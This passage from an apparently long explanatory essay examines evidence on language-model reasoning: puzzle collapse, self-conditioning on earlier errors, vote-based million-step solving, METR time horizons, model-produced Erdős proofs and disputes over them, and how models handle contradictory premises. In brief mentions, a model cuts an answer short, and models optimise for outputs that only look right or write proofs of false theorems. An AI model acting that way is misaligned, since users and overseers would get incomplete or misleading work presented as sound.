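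As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, its chain of thought got shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt barely helped. The models still failed at about the same sizes as without it on the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, even though they only had to follow instructions.

The chance of an error on each move must depend on the size of the puzzle, so errors compounding at a fixed rate don't explain these results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If the error rate were the same with five disks, a model would fail that 31-move puzzle about four times in ten, but Claude with thinking mode on solved it nearly every time. Claude also got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

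Length is an even worse guide to when models will fail if the puzzles differ. Claude failed the river puzzle with three actors and three agents, which takes 11 moves, after only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models rarely saw larger versions of this puzzle in training because few exist on the web. Familiarity affected accuracy on riddles and chess positions, and it may also affect how many steps a model can get right in a row. But the river puzzle also requires more search. The next Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while each crossing offers several choices, most of them bad.

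### What the critics got right

The most widely discussed reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Claude Opus, as Lawsen acknowledges. Its clearest point is that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's researchers had included such puzzles and marked every answer wrong. They have since removed these puzzles. The correction was necessary, but it doesn't change the main result, because they report that the models already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

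Lawsen also argues that the models reached their output limit. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, which is more than the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks for this reason. However, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk solution of 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. In a corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain missing moves, but not the wrong moves that the simulator found early in the lists.

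The remaining objection is that the Tower of Hanoi measures clerical work, because writing out a thousand moves is routine once you know the rule. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so a model could produce one by recall.

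They are right about the program, but that is not enough to support the broader claim in their title. Both sides' evidence suggests that the models knew a method but could not carry it out for long. Carrying out steps that depend on earlier ones is part of sustained inference, so the collapse is evidence of a limit on it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the models could work out a plan, at least in the Tower of Hanoi.

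Apple's researchers also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. They had DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks, one disk sooner than with random choice. So randomness wasn't the main cause, but errors could still have compounded, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

All these models date from early 2025. Quanta Magazine points out that reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An Olympiad proof takes far fewer steps than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle but far more insight, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

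### Following a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

With thinking mode off, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

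To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier mistakes rose. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too were less accurate after one with errors.

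Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it looks like pattern completion interfering with inference. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text in the way it has been going, and a long list of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Removing older turns from the conversation helped, and so did thinking mode. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern. Another possible reason is that these models work out each turn afresh, without access to their earlier chains of thought and without referring back to their earlier answers.

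The researchers then gave the models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. These models all used thinking mode. The last column applies the formula for compounding errors to their results:

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
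| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without a chain of thought, even the largest non-thinking models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not handle more than six words.

These lengths don't quite measure chains of dependent steps, because a model can add a list in groups and combine the subtotals. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices. Theorists believe a fixed number of layers can't compute these products for arbitrarily long chains. Without written steps, the models could not multiply even two matrices. Thinking mode again improved the results substantially.

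### A million moves by vote

A long task can be split into many short responses. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking mode. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Their software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer's position to the next call.

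If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, an answer that must lead by k votes is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. The chance of a million correct moves in a row is then about 99.9%, compared with effectively zero without voting. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

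Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, and it does little when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, gained little from majority voting with Gemma 3 12B on their running totals.

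The experiment also helps explain Apple's result. Meyerson and colleagues found that several models' error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Each call began from a correct, written position, whereas the models in Apple's study had to list their moves without being required to write the position after each one. The small equation solver trained by Nadgir and colleagues also became reliable only when it wrote out each new equation. So a larger tower probably makes it harder to keep track of the disks over a long response, rather than making the individual moves harder. The comparison is indirect, though, because Meyerson's and Apple's studies mostly used different models.

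Each call to the model in this experiment made at most one move, so the experiment doesn't measure how long a chain the model can sustain. The software around the model stored the position and rejected bad answers. People also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Many problems come with neither a strategy nor defined steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be divided this way.

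### Chains of 128 rules

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) seem to have found long chains that even small models can follow. They gave sixteen open-weight models a list of rules of the form "if A then B, if B then C", with random strings in place of the letters. The first statement was true, and the models had to say whether the last one was true, false or indeterminate.

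With 128 rules, fourteen of the sixteen models were right at least 95% of the time. The other two were DeepSeek-R1 models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, which scored 85% and 70% respectively. The seven instruction-tuned models, which could write no more than 128 tokens, all scored 100%.

But the correct answer to every question in this part of the test was "True", so a model could get full marks by always giving that answer. The instruction-tuned models usually also answered "True" in another part of the benchmark, where the premises contradicted each other. Their perfect scores are therefore no evidence that they followed the rules.

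The lower-scoring models may even have worked through more of the steps. A model that works through all 128 steps with 99.7% accuracy on each will reach the end without an error about 70% of the time. The differences between models are also uncertain, because each model was given only 20 questions at this length. Islam and colleagues put the weakest model's true accuracy between 48% and 86%. Including chains with a missing link, where the answer is "indeterminate", would show which models were checking the rules.

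### Hours of human work

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the most widely quoted measure of long tasks, METR's time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes rather than by the number of steps. It is not the time that the model takes or, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, the time it can work unattended.

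METR timed software engineers on its tasks and ran each model on the same tasks several times. It then fitted a curve for the model's probability P of completing a task that takes a person time t:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t.

The horizon is 2^(α/β), the time at which P is one half. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks can't measure them well.

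The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. They also found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

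Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connects the horizon to compounding errors. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate is pⁿ, where n now counts minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 25%, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord judges by eye that this simpler curve fits METR's data about as well as the original curve. On the same assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

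People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would complete well under 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the figures may mix people of different abilities. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is also evidence against a constant failure rate in models, because 28 more minutes of work should add many more chances to fail.

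Even if the constant rate were exact, a minute of human work would not be equivalent to an inference step. A person may spend the minute reading, typing or looking up a fact that a model can recall in one pass. The model may also recognise a familiar programming task and skip reasoning that a person had to do. On other tasks, it can run its code, see an error message and try again, so a mistake delays the model without ending the chain. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, but the horizon is a single number that doesn't separate these factors.

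A task can take a long time even when each step is easy. At one move a second, a person would need about 291 hours to finish the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which GPT-4.1-mini solved one easy move at a time.

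## What does solving an unsolved problem show?

A model cannot recall an answer that nobody has written down, so if it correctly solves a problem that was really open, it must have worked out at least part of the solution. Such solutions are the strongest evidence against the view that language models only recall, and models have produced several since May 2026. How much each one proves depends on whether the problem was really open, who supplied the ideas, how many failures went unreported and how far the solution goes beyond known techniques.

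The solution also has to be correct, because it is easy to write a wrong proof that nobody has written before. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that anyone in the field with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Problems that only looked open

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems.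 Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, and Weil deleted the post.

Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is retrieval. The retrieval was easy to recognise here because GPT-5 supplied the references. If a model had been trained on such a paper and reproduced its proof without citing it, mathematicians might have mistaken the proof for a discovery. This mistake is least likely for famous problems, because some specialist would probably know of an existing solution.

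### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős posed one of his most famous problems: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, most points have four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, most have twelve, because three spaces across and four up also make exactly one unit (3² + 4² = 5²). Finer grids can add more such neighbours, but the number grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below n raised to that exponent once n was large enough.

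On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this. There is a fixed ε > 0, and there are larger and larger sets of n points, with at least

n^(1 + ε)

pairs one unit apart. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give an explicit version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is tiny, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed ε at all.

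The construction starts with a grid in a high-dimensional space made up of many planes, then projects the grid onto one of them. The grid comes from a number system in which many steps have length one in every plane at once, so they still have length one after the projection. As the number of dimensions grows, these steps become numerous enough to give more pairs of points at distance one than Erdős's grid does.

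According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Alon and eight other mathematicians, including Bloom, then published a shorter version that they had verified themselves. They report that the model produced the original proof in one shot, and that people later improved the exposition with the help of Codex. A later effort formalised the result in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof had 18 pages, while the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses.

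Much of the method was already known. Alon and colleagues trace one central step to work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. The infinite sequences of number systems go back to Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, and others had used them to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The new idea was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in this problem. The model also made one part harder than necessary by not using a stronger result from the literature.

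Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Another, Daniel Litt, said it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

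Recall can't explain this proof, and neither can repeating expert opinion, since most experts probably believed the conjecture. But OpenAI hasn't published the prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether it steered the model towards looking for a counterexample.

### How many attempts failed?

A company that tries 1,000 problems and solves ten can publish the same ten papers as a company that tries only those ten and solves them all. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, described its results as a selection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

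A correct proof is still correct if failed attempts go unreported, and no plausible number of random attempts would produce 18 pages of valid mathematics. But without a record of the failures, it is impossible to tell how often a model succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measured this success rate for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They could reason at length, run code and search an offline collection of papers up to 2022, but had no internet access or human help.

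A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. At Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model that finds a correct argument can still run out of money while formalising it.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Three of the five concern graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them.

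| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours, however close its finite parts are to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n whole numbers always involve many more than log n primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
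| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Can the most edges a graph can have without containing some two-colourable pattern grow like any rational power of n from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Differences among the repeated solutions are further evidence against recall, since a model reciting a forgotten paper would be more likely to give the same argument each time. Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers. For example, the pairs from 1, 3 and 5 add up to 4, 6 and 8, and the only primes that divide these sums are 2 and 3. Astra proved that a set of n numbers always gives at least about √n such primes. Its four proofs contained three distinct arguments, two of which gave weaker bounds of about n^(1/3) and n^(1/8). The six solutions to problem 74 also seemed to contain three distinct arguments,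 though Bloom had examined them only superficially.

The First Proof project instead used ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved but had never posted solutions to online. Tao reports that in its second round, expert referees passed an answer from at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten problems. The first round showed how much work it takes to check such answers by hand. The models solved perhaps eight problems between them but also wrote "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

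### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about nine families per 100 problems, but this isn't a success rate because a family can contain several results, some results are only partial solutions, and OpenAI left out correct results it considered minor.

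OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

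The clearest later count covers only Bloom's 68 problems. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's release with many of these. The September figure of two in 68 was therefore out of date within two months, although the release didn't follow the benchmark's rules or budget. Outside mathematicians have hardly begun to check most of the other manuscripts. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay from November, says mathematicians around the world are still trying to digest them.

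Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on Erdős problem 741. The problem asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several precise meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

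A correct proof may be of little use until other mathematicians can understand it. One mathematician told a colleague that a paper in the release was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

### Ideas that users had already shared

An unpublished solution can still exist in somebody's notes. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age.

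A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Anthropic asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, and one found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic said its scientists gave only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen replied that his unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

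Mestre's group had studied the system for four years and had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. He says that they shared key findings with Claude while doing so, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them, as The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only the discovery of the pattern beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

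If Mestre's account of his research is right, his group made the finding first. That doesn't show that Claude recalled it, because two researchers can find the same pattern independently in the same public data. There is no public evidence that Claude had learned of his work, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to rule it out. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first discussed the finding with Claude.

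### Is recombining known techniques pattern completion?

The unit distance proof combined techniques that mathematicians already had, so one could argue that this is only pattern completion on a larger scale. Adamczewski and Bloom treat it as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it combines known results in ways that would count as research if a person did it. They warn that experts can need a long time to tell a new idea from repackaged old ones, and that a small change in a known method may be enough to solve even a famous problem.

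A correct proof assembled from familiar parts is a product of sustained inference, even if the model recalled every part. Unlike template matching, a valid proof requires every technique to fit the case and each step to follow from earlier ones. This fits Nadgir and colleagues' theorem about recombining short steps. If using known techniques made a proof pattern completion, most human mathematics would be pattern completion too.

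The choice of techniques is harder to classify. A model that has read most of mathematics can try methods from distant fields on one problem after another, and some will work. That would take less insight than a person needs to connect the method to the problem. Gowers observed in August 2026 that language models' most notable results had tended to be examples or counterexamples (Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*). Wide search suits such results because one success is enough. Astra's solution to problem 548 instead proves a statement about every sufficiently dense graph, using a short argument that counts the same collection of orderings in two ways.

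*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a more demanding test proposed by Peter Sarnak. A theorem prover would be given the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a number theory problem that mathematicians solved decades ago using advanced theory, and would have to settle it without any outside data or theory. Like the Logic Theorist with its stored theorems erased, the prover could not use what people had already worked out. Success would be hard to attribute to recombining what people had written, though failure would be little evidence about the prover's ability to reason with known theory.

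### Fields without a checker

In the Erdős benchmark, Astra's 66 unsuccessful attempts misled nobody, because Lean accepted only valid proofs. Without a checker, a reader has to find the one good argument among many bad ones. Litt told Scientific American that models' arguments sometimes contain an overstated version of a published result, or a crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation. A success rate that is valuable in mathematics could be useless or dangerous in medicine or law.

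Checkers also affect training, because without a mechanical test, developers can end up using reinforcement learning to reward answers that only look right. Tao warns that generative AI in general optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output. Mathematical discoveries show that a model can carry out long, valid arguments, but they are weaker evidence that it will do so in fields where its training couldn't reliably distinguish valid arguments from merely plausible ones.

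Biology falls in between, because experiments can test some claims, but slowly. Researchers can also choose among many defensible methods for the same question, as Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* points out, so there may be no single correct procedure to compare a model's work with. Claude's agents found the pattern beside the enzyme in less than a day, but when Anthropic announced the finding, its researchers had not yet established what the system does.

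## What do models do when their premises contradict each other?

Models that can settle open conjectures still often accept flawed problems. They answer questions that lack a necessary fact, and when asked to prove false theorems in 2025, the best of ten reasoning models wrote a supposed proof more than a quarter of the time. The strongest 2026 models can usually repair a contradiction if the prompt warns of it and states the premises formally. Much of the failure seems to occur because models don't check the premises, or notice a fault and answer anyway.

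### Finding something to give up

Take three statements:

- The power is on. (A)
- If the power is on, the lamp is lit. (If A then B)
- The lamp is not lit. (Not B)

A and the rule together imply that the lamp is lit, which the last statement denies. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion. For example, since the lamp is lit, either the lamp is lit or the moon is made of cheese. But the lamp is not lit, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same steps also prove that the moon isn't made of cheese, so the conclusions are worthless. A useful reasoner has to notice the contradiction, work out which statements cause it and give one of them up.

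| Give up | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A | The power is off. |
| If A then B | The power is on, but something else is wrong, such as the bulb. |
| Not B | The lamp is lit, and somebody misread it. |

Each repair removes one statement and leaves the other two consistent, so all three are minimal, and there is no purely logical reason to choose one over another. Most people would doubt the rule, because they know that bulbs fail more often than people mistake a lit lamp for a dark one.

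The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. As the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, simply adding a new statement φ to a set of beliefs K can make the set inconsistent. Revision avoids this in two steps:

K ∗ φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ.

The reasoner removes just enough from K that it no longer implies "not φ", then adds φ. If "the lamp is not lit" arrives last, it stays, and the reasoner must give up either A or the rule. AGM doesn't specify which, because it sets conditions for reasonable methods without picking one. It also gives precedence to the new statement, which *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* points out is not right in every situation. The critique *Belief Revision* notes that theories of this kind also differ on what counts as a minimal change.

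### Four ways to break a problem

| Fault | Example | A careful response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory premises | A train leaves at nine, travels for two hours and arrives at half past ten. | Report the conflict |
| Missing premise | A train leaves at nine. When does it arrive? | Ask how long the journey takes |
| False premise | Prove that 91 is prime. | Point out that 91 = 7 × 13 |
| Text against memory | A document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. | Decide which source to trust |

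A reader can tell from the text alone that premises contradict each other. A false premise may fit the rest of the question, so the reader has to know or work out that it is false. If a premise is missing, the reader has no premise to reject and can only ask for the missing one. When a document conflicts with the reader's memory, the right answer depends on whether the question is about what the document states or about what is true.

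### Contradictory rules

The November 2026 benchmark by Islam and colleagues, which tested chains of up to 128 rules, also included contradictions. The prompt contained five rules leading from a true statement to the one in question, at least one irrelevant rule, and a statement denying the result of the second rule, so a model had to take two steps before it reached the conflict. The researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct.

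The five small instruction-tuned models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.3 8B) never gave that answer in 40 questions each. Two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, together gave it once in 640 questions. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%, and none reached the researchers' 95% threshold for reliability. GPT-OSS 20B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters shared the top score.

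That DeepSeek model had scored lowest on the chains of 128 rules, which fits the suspicion that other models got them right by defaulting to "True". It found 90% of the contradictions at the end of the prompt but only 55% of those at the beginning. Most of the other small reasoning models also did better with contradictions at the end, while two of the three larger ones did better with those at the beginning.

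The zeros are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seem. The prompt included "Indeterminate" as an option but had no instruction to use it for conflicting premises. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "True" and "False" are both valid conclusions. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they tested no frontier models.

### Frontier models and conflicting laboratories

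Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a different kind of contradiction. Several laboratories have repeated one another's experiments, but a copying accident may have reversed all the signs in a laboratory's records, so that increases look like decreases. Suppose A and B report the same direction for one experiment, B and C report the same direction for another, and A and C report opposite directions for a third. If x is 1 for a laboratory with reversed records and 0 for one with intact records, then

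x_A ⊕ x_B = 0, x_B ⊕ x_C = 0, x_A ⊕ x_C = 1,

where ⊕ gives 0 for equal values and 1 for different ones. Any two of these can hold together but not all three, as with the lamp, and dropping any one of them repairs the set.

The real task had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. No answer satisfied all of them, so logic alone could not determine the answer, but a model could find the best one by counting the constraints each satisfied. One answer satisfied 23, the next best satisfied 22, and every other answer satisfied at most 21. The prompt warned that one relation might be wrong. In each of 48 cases, a model had to classify all 12 laboratories correctly without tools.

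The researchers stated the constraints either formally or as scientific reports. In one set of reports, the rival answer was closer to what a biologist would expect. In the other set, the researchers removed that advantage by reversing both laboratories' findings for selected experiments, which left every constraint unchanged.

| Model | Formal | Reports, biology favours the rival | Reports, biology neutral |
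|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 69% |

Claude Opus 5 could evidently solve the logical problem, but when biology favoured a rival answer, it chose that answer in 71% of cases. Part of the difficulty was working out which reports belonged together. When the researchers asked Claude to formalise the same evidence, it got 44% right, which rose to 92% when they added a sentence explaining that two laboratories had performed each experiment. Neither the framing nor the added sentence made a statistically significant difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

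Relying on expectations is sometimes reasonable. If a laboratory's records repeatedly contradict well-known biology, that is a reason to think they are reversed. But the rival answer broke two constraints, and the prompt allowed for only one error. Comparisons between the two companies' models also need care, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the reports and proposed the expected directions. Since the prompt announced a possible error, the study tests whether models can repair a contradiction, not whether they would have noticed it.

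### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All roses need water, and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. By the same reasoning, all cats would be dogs, since both need water. A valid argument can also have a false conclusion, as in "All mammals can fly, and whales are mammals, so whales can fly."

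People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and language models judged the validity of syllogisms, which are short logical arguments, more accurately when the content supported the logic. On simpler inferences, the content made little difference to either.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause in models' activations. They found that the directions representing validity and plausibility were very similar, and that the more similar they were, the more a model's judgements depended on content. Changing the activations along one direction also affected judgements about the other, so the link between the overlap and the dependence on content is more than a correlation. Models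 that wrote a chain of thought depended less on content, although their two directions overlapped about as much. The researchers examined only the last token before the judgement, so they could not see how the written steps helped.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models learn this confusion because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, but they did not test this. The confusion makes it harder to deal with contradictions. For example, mathematicians often refute a claim by assuming it is true and deriving consequences until two of them contradict each other, which requires reasoning validly from a premise they think is false.

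### A document against the model's memory

A text in the prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. The model may also have learned several versions of a fact, and its answer can then change with the phrasing of the question. Researchers who supplied conflicting texts have reported very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept the answer they had learned 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent passages supporting the new answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) put 50 to 100 passages in the prompt, and models gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. Differences in the quality and amount of evidence could explain most of the disagreement.

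AGM recommends following the text, since the text is the new information, but doing so makes a model easy to mislead. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.2 questions that it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible text that conflicted with the correct answer.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that a text was least likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This resistance is misplaced for facts that change, because a recent document is more likely to be right about them than what the model learned in training.

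Models probably have no simple internal switch between text and memory. Earlier research found attention heads (components of a model's attention layers) that seemed to promote one or the other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which these heads could swap roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably.

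### Missing premises

If a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, the owner can't work out her dog's dose without knowing its weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including mathematics and science problems whose background information they had deleted. A response passed if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

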